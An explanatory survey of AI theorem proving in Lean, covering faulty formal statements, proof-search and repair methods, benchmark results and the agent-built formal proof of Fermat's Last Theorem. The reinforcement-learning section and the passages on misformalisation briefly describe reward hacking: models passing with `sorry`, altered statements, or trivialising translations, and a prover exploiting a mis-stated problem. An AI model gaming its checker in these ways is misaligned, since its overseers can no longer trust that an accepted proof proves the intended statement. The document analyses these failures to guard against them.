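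The checkers raised 4,833 warnings across all five collections and their variants, which contain about 10,300 problems, including many duplicates. Nearly a third of the warnings were about possible division by zero, and most were probably harmless. But 398 came with a proof that something was wrong, such as a counterexample or a contradiction between the hypotheses. Half of these were in ProverBench, where 199 problems had been written as axioms, so a prover could have "solved" those problems by citing them.

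Correcting faulty statements can raise or lower provers' scores. Ammanamanchi and colleagues picked 20 problems that were impossible as written. Two provers had solved none of them, but after the statements were corrected, one solved three and the other solved two. On ProofNet, where many of the faulty statements were too easy, the corrections lowered scores.

*Formal Conjectures* describes an audit of 100 solved problems from its collection, which found 14 unfaithful statements. Seven differed slightly from the original but were at least as hard, four were impossible to prove, and three were too weak. The project reports 291 corrected misstatements across the whole collection. Browning and colleagues looked at the same collection in October 2026 and counted 511 corrections.

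### Open problems solved in a different form

In November 2025 Aristotle proved Erdős problem 124, one of more than a thousand questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős that Thomas Bloom collects on a website. In the discussion *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), Buzzard first responded that someone who knew the problem should confirm that the formal statement was correct. Erdős had described the problem in three papers but left out a condition in two of them, and Aristotle had proved the version without that condition, which is much easier.

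In problem 480 the mistake was in the Lean code. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, it required m ≠ 0 instead of n ≠ 0. The mathematician Baez notes that Aristotle used the error to find a trivial proof.

Other problems are hard to count because their wording is vague or they have several parts. An AI agent from Google DeepMind proved or disproved nine formal statements of Erdős problems, and *Formal Conjectures* describes these as nine resolved problems. According to a more careful count in *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), the nine statements belong to seven problems, four of which the agent clearly settled. The answer to problem 741 depends on what "density" means. The agent disproved one reading and proved another, and a third is still open. It settled two of the three parts of problem 12, and only a variant of problem 138.

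Formalising a problem can also improve its original wording. When people tried to state Erdős problem 978 in Lean, they found that it needed several extra conditions, and Bloom's website now includes them. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) recounts that, when the first AI proof of that problem appeared, the posted wording was so vague that nobody was sure what Erdős had intended.

OpenAI's 2026 result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, used a statement already in the Formal Conjectures collection, so OpenAI could not have adjusted it to suit the proof. Readers still need to know what the statement covers. The official prize problem lists four alternatives, and OpenAI proved the two in which an outside force acts on the fluid.

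### Is a proof evidence that the statement is right?

Buzzard argues that the proof by Axiom's system is by far the strongest evidence that Axiom stated the classification theorem correctly. This is a good argument for that theorem. If the library's definition of the Monster, the largest sporadic group, had mistakenly described some other group, the real Monster would be a finite simple group missing from the list. The theorem would then be false, and no valid proof could exist.

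But the argument can only reveal mistakes that make a theorem false. If one of the definitions were loose enough to cover many extra groups, or if the definition of "simple" were too strict, the theorem would be weaker than intended but still true. To guard against this, one could prove that each sporadic group in the library is simple and has the right number of elements.

The audit of 100 problems in the Formal Conjectures collection found 14 unfaithful statements, only four of which were unprovable. Proving the other 96 would still leave ten unfaithful statements, although only three of those would be too weak. Most of these problems are easier to state than the classification theorem, where a random mistake is more likely to make the statement unprovable.

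A proof of an open problem can be a sign that the formal statement is wrong. For example, 30 of 1,000 formal statements of open problems might be easy to prove because of mistakes in formalizing them. A model that proves all 30 and 1 per cent of the rest will produce about 40 proofs, and three quarters of them will be of the wrong statement. For a known theorem, mathematicians can check whether the formal proof follows a similar route to the existing one. A very short proof of a famous open problem should make people reread the formal statement first.

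The evidence is also weaker when the same system writes the statement and the proof. In *Fel's Conjecture on Syzygies of Numerical Semigroups* (2026), mathematicians described the problem to Axiom's prover in ordinary language and told it to state and prove the conjecture in Lean. Such a system could choose a statement it can prove. Cornish and colleagues describe an extreme case, a translator that turns every valid claim into 0 = 0. Lean would accept a proof every time, but the proofs would not establish the original claims.

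## How do language models write formal proofs?

Once someone has settled the formal statement, a prover has to replace the `sorry` with a proof. One small theorem is enough to compare the methods. It states that twice the product of two real numbers is at most the sum of their squares:

```
theorem two_ab (a b : ℝ) : 2 * a * b ≤ a ^ 2 + b ^ 2 := by sorry
```

On paper the proof takes one line. A square is never negative, so 0 ≤ (a − b)² = a² − 2ab + b², and adding 2ab to both sides gives the theorem.

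### One tactic at a time

According to Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Prove2Me*, OpenAI's GPT-f was the first system whose machine-generated proofs entered a formal library, in 2020. It and many later provers wrote one tactic at a time. The model reads the current goal and proposes several tactics, and Lean runs each one. For `two_ab` the results might be:

- `positivity` fails, because it only works on goals such as 0 ≤ x.
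- `rw [add_comm]` succeeds and swaps a² and b², which is no help.
- `have h := sq_nonneg (a - b)` succeeds and adds the fact 0 ≤ (a − b)² to the assumptions.

The model can then propose tactics for each new state, so the possible proofs form a tree. With ten candidates at every step, there are ten billion ten-step paths. To choose among them, the search program needs an estimate of how close each state is to a finished proof. A neural network trained on earlier searches usually provides it. In this example, a good estimate would rate the state with the extra fact as closer to finished, because `nlinarith`, a tactic for inequalities that involve products, finishes the proof from there. When a tactic splits a goal into several parts, the search has to prove all of them.

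Google DeepMind's AlphaProof combined this kind of search with reinforcement learning. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) it solved three of the six problems. A separate geometry system solved a fourth, which brought the total to a silver-medal score.

Tree search never builds on a step that Lean has rejected, but it calls Lean constantly, and the model chooses each small step without writing down a plan. As models became better at long reasoning, developers let them write more of the proof at once.

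### Whole proofs and sketches

In whole-proof generation, the model writes a complete proof from the statement, and Lean checks it. If the proof fails, the model starts over. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, released in 2025, proved 88.9 per cent of the competition problems in miniF2F this way. PutnamBench, a set of 672 problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates, was much harder. *Pythagoras-Prover* reports that DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 47 of them, with up to 1,024 attempts at each.

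Even strong models rarely write a long formal proof correctly without running it. *AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) contains 341 theorems from 24 advanced mathematical sources, with formal statements written by experts. Given 230 of these theorems and allowed a single reply with no tools, GPT-5.6 Sol proved six and Gemini 3.7 Flash proved three. When the models could run Lean and revise their work, they proved 163 and 148 respectively.

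A model can also write a sketch, which states the main steps and leaves their proofs for later:

```
theorem two_ab (a b : ℝ) : 2 * a * b ≤ a ^ 2 + b ^ 2 := by
  have h : 0 ≤ (a - b) ^ 2 := by sorry
  have e : (a - b) ^ 2 = a ^ 2 - 2 * a * b + b ^ 2 := by sorry
  linarith
```

Lean can check that the last line follows from the two steps before anyone has proved them. The gaps are separate problems. `exact sq_nonneg (a - b)` fills the first, and `ring`, a tactic for algebraic identities, fills the second. If a step is false, the model has to change the sketch.

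DeepSeek used sketches to make training data for DeepSeek-Prover-V2. A general model broke hard theorems into steps, a small prover proved the steps, and the assembled proofs became training examples. ByteDance's Seed-Prover, also from 2025, states useful lemmas as separate theorems before it attempts the main one, and keeps the lemmas it proves for use in later attempts. According to *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026), Seed-Prover solved 331 PutnamBench problems.

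### Repairing a proof from error messages

A failed proof usually comes with an error message that helps to fix it. Suppose a model first tries to prove `two_ab` with `linarith`, a tactic for linear inequalities. Lean's message, slightly tidied, is:

```
error: linarith failed to find a contradiction
a b : ℝ
h : a ^ 2 + b ^ 2 < 2 * a * b
⊢ False
```

The tactic has assumed the opposite of the theorem and tried to derive a contradiction by adding and scaling inequalities. It treats a², b² and ab as unrelated unknowns, so it finds nothing. The proof needs a fact that connects them, and the model tries one from memory:

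```
  nlinarith [square_nonneg (a - b)]

error: Unknown identifier `square_nonneg`
```

The idea is right, but Mathlib has no lemma with that name. A search for the pattern `0 ≤ _ ^ 2` finds `sq_nonneg`, and Lean accepts the third attempt:

```
theorem two_ab (a b : ℝ) : 2 * a * b ≤ a ^ 2 + b ^ 2 := by
  nlinarith [sq_nonneg (a - b)]
```

Goedel-Prover-V2, a 2025 model from a group led by Princeton researchers, learned to revise its proofs in this way. It solved 86 PutnamBench problems with 184 attempts at each. *Pythagoras-Prover* later solved 93, but with 2,048 attempts. The two are different models, so the comparison only suggests that repair saves attempts.

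Arnal and colleagues have cleaner evidence. They took tools away from the same two models on 72 of their problems. The models could run Lean either by testing fragments in a scratch session or by building the whole project.

| Tools available | Solved by Gemini 3.7 Flash | Solved by GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| All tools (three runs) | 36–38 | 43–44 |
| No scratch session | 36 | 45 |
| No library search tool | 35 | 44 |
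| No project build | 24 | 39 |
| Neither way of running Lean | 1 | 4 |
| Only reading and editing files | 1 | 1 |

Either way of running Lean partly makes up for the loss of the other. Without both, the models solve almost nothing.

### Finding the right lemma

No model has memorized the names and exact statements of all the theorems in Mathlib. Some early provers, such as LeanDojo's, used a separate model to select relevant theorems and add them to the prover's input with each goal. Newer systems let the model search when it needs to. Loogle finds theorems that match a pattern, such as `0 ≤ _ ^ 2`, and other tools accept a description in English. A model can also search Mathlib's source files for a word.

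Library search seems to make little difference in the table, possibly because the models could still search the files. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) removed every means of looking things up or testing a fragment, and Gemini 3 Flash then solved 49 of 100 Putnam problems instead of 69. Restoring any one search tool, or the scratch session, recovered most of the difference.

Access to the informal proof made little difference. Arnal and colleagues ran two models on all 341 theorems with and without the textbook. Claude Opus 5 solved 204 with it and 200 without it, and Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 136 with it and 133 without it. The models probably knew most of the mathematics already. Some runs without the textbook found shorter arguments that suited Lean better.

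### Training on the checker's verdict

Developers can also use Lean's verdicts to train a model. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at `two_ab` and Lean accepts two. The training program gives the accepted attempts a reward of 1 and the others 0. It then adjusts the model to make attempts like the accepted ones more likely and attempts like the rejected ones less likely. This is called reinforcement learning. The developers need to supply only statements, not proofs. Their grader also has to check that the model used no `sorry` and left the statement unchanged, or the model will learn to earn rewards without proving the statement.

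If all eight attempts fail, or all succeed, the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from them. Developers therefore need theorems that the model can prove only some of the time. In 2025, DeepSeek trained its prover on the smaller steps of hard theorems, and Goedel-Prover-V2 used generated problems of gradually increasing difficulty.

AlphaProof trained on tens of millions of formal statements that a model had translated from informal problems. Many translations were unfaithful, but this does little harm in training, because the prover can still learn from a mistranslated problem if it can prove or refute it. For the hardest olympiad problems, AlphaProof also generated variants and trained on them before returning to the original.

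### Specialist provers and general models

In 2025 the strongest provers were mostly models trained specifically for Lean. General models could already help. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes a coding agent that completed many proof steps but still needed a person as its "project manager". By late 2026, general models had matched the specialized models on most benchmarks.

Moalla and colleagues tested how much of this progress depends on elaborate systems built around the model. In their program, h1, the model edits a Lean file without a prescribed plan, and Lean compiles the file after every edit. When the model submits the file, a separate checker compares the proof with the original statement. If the checker rejects it, the model writes a summary of what it has proved, what failed and which lemmas looked useful. It then continues from the same file with that summary in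 place of the long transcript. One successful run went through 1,123 summaries.

They compared h1 with Goedel-Architect, which makes a graph of lemmas and assigns them to separate agents. Both systems used the same DeepSeek model. h1 solved 598 PutnamBench problems with one run per problem, at about $1.08 per problem. Goedel-Architect solved 597 at about $1.47 per problem, with up to four runs per problem and informal proofs to start from.

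The details of a simple loop still affect how many problems it solves. Another program, AxProverBase, makes the model rewrite the whole proof after each round of errors. With Gemini 3 Flash and a budget of $20 per problem, it solved 18 of 100 Putnam problems, while h1 solved 69. In a related test, h1 solved 50 problems when the model summarised the transcript after every turn, 72 when it summarised after ten turns, and 60 when it waited for 200.

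More elaborate systems still did better on a few problems. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, which runs several provers in parallel, solved Erdős problem 125, while h1 failed in all 16 attempts. But on five other open Erdős problems, one long h1 run succeeded more often than three runs of the simpler version of AlphaProof Nexus (82.5 against 75.4 per cent), and each success cost less.

The progress on PutnamBench has been very fast:

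| System | Year of result | Solved out of 672 | Attempts at each problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 2025 | 47 | 1,024 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 2025 | 86 | 184, with repair |
| Seed-Prover | 2025 | 331 | a long search |
| GPT-5.5 in h1 | 2026 | 670 | one long run |
| Aleph Prover | 2026 | 672 | a long search |

An attempt in the first row is one short piece of text, while a run of h1 can last for hours, so the table compares systems more than models. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* reports an average of about six hours and $74 per problem. *Numina Fuse* (2026) includes leaderboard results showing that several other systems had also solved all 672 problems by September 2026.

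PutnamBench can therefore no longer separate the best systems, and its older problems have been public for years. These are the best results on other benchmarks in the autumn of 2026, as reported by Arnal and colleagues, Moalla and colleagues, and Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026):

| Benchmark | Problems | Solved | Best system |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMO 2026 | 6 olympiad problems | 6 | GPT-5.6 Sol in h1, and others |
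| ProofBench | 100 undergraduate and graduate problems | 100 | Claude Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1; AlephProver |
| FATE-X | 100 algebra problems at doctoral level | 90 | GPT-5.6 Sol in h1 |
| AutoformBench | 341 theorems from advanced sources | 281 | GPT-6 Astra |
| FC100-solved | 100 solved problems from Formal Conjectures | 78 | GPT-5.6 Sol in h1 |
| FormalQualBench | 23 graduate-level theorems | 14 | GPT-5.6 Sol in h1 |

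GPT-5.6 Sol was the strongest model in the h1 tests, so newer models would probably score higher in those rows. On ProofBench, three general models matched the specialist AlephProver at much lower cost. Claude Sonnet 5.5 cost $0.56 per problem, compared with $9.35 for AlephProver. AlephProver solved its last problem only after Vals AI raised the spending limit from $75 to $500 per problem.

All these benchmarks supply the formal statement, so they measure how well a model writes proofs, not how well it translates mathematical statements into formal ones. AutoformBench comes closest to formalising a book, because Mathlib lacks much of what the proofs need. In GPT-6 Astra's accepted solutions, 94 per cent of the proof code consists of supporting definitions and lemmas that the model had to write first.

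Specialized systems still lead on some of the hardest material. Lean's public leaderboard collects difficult theorems that were meant to be mostly out of reach of public models when it launched. Seed Prover led an early version of the rankings with 45 theorems solved. Axiom Prover leads a later version with 264, including John Milnor's discovery that a seven-dimensional sphere can have more than one smooth structure. Companies choose whether to submit solutions, so the rankings don't compare all systems under equal conditions.

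### Splitting a theorem among agents

A large proof may not fit in one file or in the text that a model can read at once. Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* describes a team of agents that solved eight of that year's 12 Putnam problems by the end of the contest and the other four in the following days. One of the team's proofs has 78 theorems and 1,333 lines. GPT-5.2 later solved all 12 by itself in h1, so problems of this size no longer require a team, but a formalisation with thousands of theorems still needs some way to divide the work.

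If many agents edit the same files, they get in each other's way, and a small change can force Lean to recompile everything that depends on it. Chen and colleagues built Prove2Me, a platform that avoids both problems by storing each theorem's statement separately from its proof. An agent can prove a theorem using other statements that are still unproved. Those statements become new tasks, and nobody can change them once they are on the platform. When agents have proved them all, the platform marks the original theorem as proved.

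Chen and colleagues show how this works with the sensitivity conjecture, which Hao Huang proved in 2019. Take all strings of n zeros and ones, and call two strings neighbours if they differ in exactly one place. The theorem states that in any set of more than half the strings, some string has at least √n neighbours in the set. The Lean proof divides it into three main lemmas:

- A certain matrix with 2ⁿ rows has the eigenvalue √n for half of its eigenvalues and −√n for the other half.
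- If someone keeps the rows and columns for more than half the strings, the largest eigenvalue of the smaller matrix is still at least √n.
- That eigenvalue is at most the largest number of neighbours that any string has in the set.

The second lemma follows from Cauchy's interlace theorem, a general result about matrices that other projects can reuse. A small extra lemma connects the matrix to the strings. Separate agents can prove these statements without reading one another's proofs.

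Agents also propose false statements. In this project, one agent's lemma was missing a boundary case. Another agent disproved it, and the first added the missing condition. Such errors waste work but can't make the final theorem false, because Lean will not accept a proof of a false lemma. People need to check only the main statement, its definitions and a few milestones.

### From the prime number theorem to whole textbooks

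In September 2025, the company Math Inc. used AI to formalise the prime number theorem, which describes how common primes are among large numbers. Hales calls this only "quasi" autoformalization, because people had to help whenever the AI got stuck. In January 2026, Josef Urban reported 130,000 lines of formal topology, covering large parts of a standard textbook, after two weeks' work. He used a proof assistant other than Lean, one based on set theory.

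In March, Math Inc. formalised the proof of which sphere packing is densest in 24 dimensions. The formal proof was about 500,000 lines long and was later pruned to 200,000. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which took people 20 work-years, is also about 500,000 lines long. In May, a group at Meta formalised a large part of 26 textbooks in a project called ATLAS.

Costs seem to have fallen too. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier project that used about 30,000 agent runs to formalise a combinatorics textbook in a week, at an estimated cost of $100,000. That summer, contributors to Prove2Me formalised a textbook on bandit algorithms, which are methods for choosing between options with unknown rewards. They finished in 13 days, using six agents and two subscriptions that cost about $400 in total. Each project produced between 130,000 and 151,000 lines. The comparison is rough because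 the second group had newer models and flat-rate subscriptions, and the books differ in difficulty.

Taylor, a mathematician, describes the same change. In February 2026, formalising a research paper with AI was difficult, and the code was very poor. By November, more than a dozen of Taylor's colleagues had formalised papers. One had never used Lean before March and had since produced several million lines of it.

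### How Claude formalised Fermat's Last Theorem

On September 4, Anthropic announced the first complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Tianyi Peng, an Anthropic researcher whose group at Columbia University had helped build Prove2Me, started the project to see how far Claude could get. The model was an internal research version of Claude, roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1, and was not a specialist prover.

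The first attempts had some early success but failed when the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. Anthropic then moved the work to Prove2Me, where dozens of agents shared one graph of statements. The graph recorded which theorems depended on which, so an agent could choose its next task without remembering the whole project. Agents could also search English descriptions of earlier results and reuse them.

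The agents followed a 1995 exposition of the published proof. In that proof, if the equation had a solution, it would produce an elliptic curve with very unusual properties. Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor proved that such a curve must correspond to a modular form, a highly symmetric kind of function. Kenneth Ribet's theorem implies that there would then also be a modular form of a particular simple kind, but none exists. The agents also adapted 106 files from two earlier human-led Lean projects.

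Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* gives a timeline of the run, which began on August 7. The agents had proved about 2,100 theorems by the second day and more than 10,000 by the sixth. On the fifth morning, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of a major theorem by Barry Mazur, but they finished the part they needed that evening. They closed the last gap at 10 pm on August 17.

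The final proof uses about 29,500 of the 30,300 theorems that the agents proved. It contains 13 million lines of Lean, or about 10.5 million without automatically generated boilerplate. The agents produced about six billion tokens, roughly 460 per line of the final code.

People gave little guidance. Peng occasionally set priorities, for example by telling the agents to finish Mazur's theorem soon, and others offered encouragement. According to Anthropic, people wrote no mathematics during the run and no Lean except the one-line statement of the theorem. The 11 days cover only the successful run, and about 7 per cent of the non-boilerplate lines came from earlier failed attempts.

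Agents usually checked whether another agent's statement was true before anyone tried to prove it. On the last day, one reviewer approved a false lemma after arguing that a certain case was fine, but a second reviewer computed the case and found a counterexample. Other problems were ordinary programming errors. One file failed with the message "Ambiguous term" because Mathlib uses the name `Gamma` for both a function and a family of groups. The agent fixed it by specifying which one to use.

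DAPLab (2026), Peng's group at Columbia, credits Prove2Me with making the proof possible. The failure of earlier attempts supports this, but nobody has repeated the run with the same model and a different platform. One drawback of the method is that, because agents proved each theorem in isolation, about two in five of the theorem statements in the proof files repeat one from another file word for word.

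Kevin Buzzard, who leads the human project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, writes in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that mathematicians learn essentially nothing new about the theorem from the result, since they already believed the proof. But he considers the result important evidence of what autoformalization can do. His own project continues because it also aims to add general definitions to Mathlib and explain the modern proof to people.

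In a smaller experiment, Anthropic researchers used three personal Claude subscriptions and Prove2Me to formalise Vinogradov's theorem in three days. The theorem states that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. The experiment suggests that a major theorem can be formalised without a laboratory's budget.

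## What do models still find hard about formal proof?

By November 2026 the best model could formalise most textbook theorems, but there were still some that no model could formalise. Arnal and colleagues gave nine models the 341 theorems of AutoformBench, each with the textbook's own proof and a budget of up to $200. All nine models proved the same 129 theorems, and 59 remained unproved. GPT-6 Astra proved 281, and the other eight proved only one theorem that it did not.

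### How failed proofs go wrong

In *Evaluation of LLMs for Mathematical Formalization in Lean* (2026), Klingner, Bladek and colleagues sorted about 56,000 failed attempts by 14 models according to Lean's error messages. The models worked on 50 competition problems from miniF2F and 50 theorems from miniCTX, which supplies the definitions and lemmas that each theorem depends on. Each model made 32 separate attempts to prove each theorem. In another test, it revised a single proof up to 32 times using Lean's messages, but could not search the library.

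| Error | Example | Share of failures, miniF2F | Share of failures, miniCTX |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tactic failed | `rw` found nothing to rewrite | 11.5% | 16.5% |
| Invalid syntax | an unexpected symbol | 8.0% | 18.7% |
| Goals left unproved | one case is missing | 18.1% | 9.8% |
| No usable proof | the model wrote `sorry` or sent nothing | 16.4% | 10.2% |
| Type mismatch | a natural number where Lean expects a real one | 11.4% | 9.1% |
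| Unknown name | an invented lemma | 5.6% | 9.3% |
| Elaboration failed | Lean could not fill in a missing detail | 2.8% | 9.6% |
| Surplus tactics | the proof continues after it is complete | 9.6% | 4.4% |
| Automatic arithmetic failed | `linarith` could not prove the goal | 10.1% | 0.6% |
| Lean ran out of time | a tactic searched for too long | 2.2% | 6.2% |
| Other | | 4.2% | 5.6% |

These figures show where a proof broke down, but not necessarily why the theorem was hard, because a model with no idea how to prove something can produce any of these errors. The shares also reflect each model's habits. Claude Opus 4.7 was one of the two best models, but 27 per cent of its failures contained no usable proof, mostly because it wrote `sorry` when it was stuck. Gemini 3 Flash rarely did that, but 19 per cent of its failures came from tactics it added after the proof was complete.

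Other researchers read the failed proofs. *LeanCat* (2025), a benchmark in category theory, found more mistakes of meaning or strategy than simple syntax errors. In one case, a model had to show that something exists and chose an empty category as its example, which left it with a false statement to prove. *MA-ProofBench* (2026), which covers mathematical analysis, found mainly invented names and unfinished proofs. On its harder level, Gemini 3.1 Pro left 80 proofs unfinished.

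*CAM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in applied mathematics, examined both single attempts and agents that can run Lean and revise their work. The agents fixed some of the local errors. The remaining problems were mostly missing library material and trouble organising long proofs.

### Difficulties that have mostly passed

**Invented lemma names.** In an example from *Construction-Verification* (February 2026), a model cited `convexHull_eq_sInter` to prove a fact about convex hulls, and Lean rejected the name. The paper concludes that models rely on memorised patterns and that their ability probably won't transfer to unfamiliar libraries. But Mathlib does contain this theorem as `convexHull_eq_iInter`, which differs by one letter, and a library search would have found it. In the June study by Klingner and colleagues, unknown names caused 7.7 per cent of failures, even without search. An agent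 that can search and run Lean can usually fix such a mistake with another attempt.

**Mixing Lean 3 with Lean 4.** Mathlib moved to Lean 4 in 2023, but models had also learned from years of Lean 3 code. The two versions write the same proof differently:

```
-- Lean 3
theorem swap (a b : ℕ) : a + b = b + a :=
begin
  rw nat.add_comm,
end

-- Lean 4
theorem swap (a b : ℕ) : a + b = b + a := by
  rw [Nat.add_comm]
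```

None of the error analyses above counts this mistake separately. It would mostly appear as invalid syntax or an unknown name, and those two categories made up 22 per cent of the failures in the June study. Lean 3 syntax and names therefore probably explain only a small share of failures.

**Library changes after training.** Mathlib's contributors keep renaming and moving theorems, so what a model remembers goes out of date. AutoformBench uses Lean 4.32.2, which is probably newer than most of the training data of Claude Opus 4.8, a May 2026 model. Claude still proved 150 theorems in the test, where it could search the library's files but had no internet access.

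AlphaProof proved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, and GPT-5.6 Sol proved all six from 2026. Researchers now also test models on open conjectures. In May 2026 a Google DeepMind agent proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, according to *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri, 2026). By August the best general model had settled 147 of them, according to *Language models resolving OEIS conjectures* (Adamczewski, 2026). The two counts aren't directly comparable, because the second includes disproofs and the tests used different programs and budgets.

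### Steps that are invisible on paper

On paper, both sides of this equation are just n − 1:

```
example (n : ℕ) (h : 1 ≤ n) : ((n - 1 : ℕ) : ℝ) = (n : ℝ) - 1 := by
  rw [Nat.cast_sub h, Nat.cast_one]
```

The left side subtracts natural numbers and then converts the result to a real number, while the right side converts n first. For n = 0 the left side is 0 and the right side is −1, so the proof needs `h`. A long calculation can contain dozens of such conversions, called coercions. Tactics for real arithmetic may treat the converted difference as an unknown unrelated to n until the model rewrites it.

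Strong models seem to handle coercions better. Type mismatches made up 28 per cent of failures for GPT-OSS, an open model, but under 3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7. For the best models, coercions now mostly make proofs longer.

Types that are equal only by proof cause more trouble. Lean won't even let a model ask whether an array of length 0 + n equals an array of length n, because it treats their types as different:

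```
example (n : ℕ) (v : Vector ℕ (0 + n)) (w : Vector ℕ n) : v = w := by sorry
-- error: w has type Vector ℕ n, but Lean expects Vector ℕ (0 + n)

example (n : ℕ) (v : Vector ℕ (0 + n)) (w : Vector ℕ n) :
    v.cast (Nat.zero_add n) = w := by sorry
```

The second version converts `v` first. The same problem appears in algebra with sequences of spaces indexed by integers. A mathematician treats the space at position k + 1 − 1 as the space at position k, but Lean requires a conversion.

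Paper proofs also leave out conditions that readers take for granted. A mathematician splits the integral of a sum into two integrals without comment. The theorem in Mathlib that does this has two hypotheses:

```
theorem integral_add (hf : Integrable f μ) (hg : Integrable g μ) :
    ∫ x, f x + g x ∂μ = ∫ x, f x ∂μ + ∫ x, g x ∂μ
```

To prove in Lean that the integral of f + g equals the integral of f plus the integral of g, a model has to prove that f and g are both integrable. Lean defines the integral of a non-integrable function as 0, so the equation can fail when f and g aren't integrable but their sum is. Formal statements also need explicit conditions. The Lean version of a theorem from Guth and Maynard's *New large value estimates for Dirichlet polynomials* includes the conditions N > 0, V > 0 and T > 1, with a comment that they are necessary.

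### What the library lacks

To make up for gaps in Mathlib, GPT-6 Astra wrote a median of 24 supporting definitions and lemmas for each theorem it proved in AutoformBench. The median proof has 300 lines of code, and the longest has 2,640.

Arnal and colleagues found that the longer Astra's proof was, the fewer models had proved the theorem. The correlation was −0.84, where −1 would mean the two rankings were exact opposites. Missing theory may make these theorems hard, but a long proof also gives a model more chances to fail. Access to the textbook's proof barely changed the results, which suggests the models usually knew the argument and struggled to build it in Lean.

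Building a theory requires choosing definitions, and Lean doesn't warn about bad choices. A model that makes an array's length part of the array's type may write a hundred lines before converting between these types becomes a problem. By then, changing the definition means redoing the lemmas that depend on it.

Missing definitions also limit which theorems people can test models on. Xena's *The Annals Challenge*, from August 2026, introduced the 50 statements by Browning and colleagues, which cover about 20 per cent of the papers in the *Annals of Mathematics* since 2020. Buzzard calls covering anywhere near 100 per cent a formidable challenge, because many of the main theorems mention advanced objects that someone would have to define first.

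A prover may well be able to prove a theorem once it has a formal statement. Axiom Prover's solutions on the Lean leaderboard include at least seven theorems from the *Annals* collection. One is that an algorithm can multiply two n-digit numbers in about n log n steps, and another is that every smooth closed curve in the plane contains the corners of a rectangle of any given shape. However, the leaderboard is a weaker test of building theory, because its problems are chosen to need at most about a page of definitions beyond Mathlib.

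### Keeping track of a long proof

A model's context window limits how much text it can read at once. When the window is nearly full, the AutoformBench program has the model summarise the conversation, much as h1 does. These summaries help weaker models a great deal. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash proved 79 theorems before its first summary and another 101 afterwards. Stronger models can often finish without one, and GPT-6 Astra never needed a summary in a successful run.

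Some models stop too early. Arnal and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5 in their own simple program and in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The model proved 20 theorems only in Claude Code and 13 only in the simple program. In 18 of the 20, both runs followed the same mathematical approach, but the run in the simple program ended before the proof was complete. The benchmark's program normally rejects a report of failure until the model has used a tenth of its budget.

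Projects with thousands of lemmas also need good estimates of how hard each part is. Anthropic recounts that on the fourth day of the Fermat project, one agent estimated that a lemma would take days. Another agent saw that the lemma's proof relied on Ribet's theorem, which was expected to take months. An error like this can lead agents to start work they can't finish yet.

### Time and memory

Lean limits the computation it uses for each definition or theorem. A tactic that searches too widely, or a comparison of two types that unfolds too many definitions, can exceed the limit even if the mathematics is right. The model then has to find the slow step and give Lean more help, or split the proof into smaller lemmas.

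The largest proofs can take a lot of memory and time to check. Buzzard writes on Xena that when Anthropic asked him to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine quickly ran out of memory. Anthropic then lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Even on that machine, he reports, the proof took nearly 20 times as long to compile as Mathlib. The proof has only about five times as many lines as Mathlib, so each line took nearly four times as long on average.

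### From an informal proof to a formal one

AutoformBench gives models a textbook proof of every theorem, so a model's failure rate is one measure of the gap between informal and formal proof. GPT-6 Astra failed to formalise 18 per cent of the proofs, and Claude Opus 4.8 failed on 56 per cent.

Another measure, for new mathematics, is the share of results in OpenAI's October 2026 release that come with a complete Lean proof. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count 372 problems in the release and report that this share is 42 per cent. Formalisation did not necessarily fail for the other 58 per cent, since Buzzard's impression is that OpenAI published before some of the formal proofs were finished.

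Part of the gap may also come from errors in the informal proofs. OpenAI has withdrawn three of the papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. Lean would have rejected a step with the wrong sign if the formal statement was right.

Formal benchmarks are easier than exams in one respect. If an exam asks for the smallest number with some property, the formal version usually states the answer, for example "the smallest such number is 12", and the model only has to prove it. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Discover and Prove*, call this convention "Easy Mode" and rewrote two benchmarks so that the system has to find the answer before proving it.

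### Weaker and open models

The table compares the nine models in AutoformBench. The last two columns cover only the 129 theorems that all nine proved. For each theorem, Arnal and colleagues compared each model's cost and code length with the lowest among the nine, and these columns give the median ratios.

| Model | Proved out of 341 | Cost (lowest = 1) | Lines of code (lowest = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
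| GPT-6 Astra | 281 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 211 | 4.8 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 201 | 5.7 | 1.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 181 | 8.6 | 1.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (open) | 180 | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 179 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Kimi K3 (open) | 165 | 11.4 | 2.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 152 | 9.8 | 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 150 | 9.7 | 1.6 |

The best open model proved about as many theorems as Claude Fable 5 at a fraction of the cost, but it proved 101 fewer than GPT-6 Astra. Weaker models mostly prove theorems that stronger ones also prove. In a typical pair, the weaker model proved only two that the stronger one missed.

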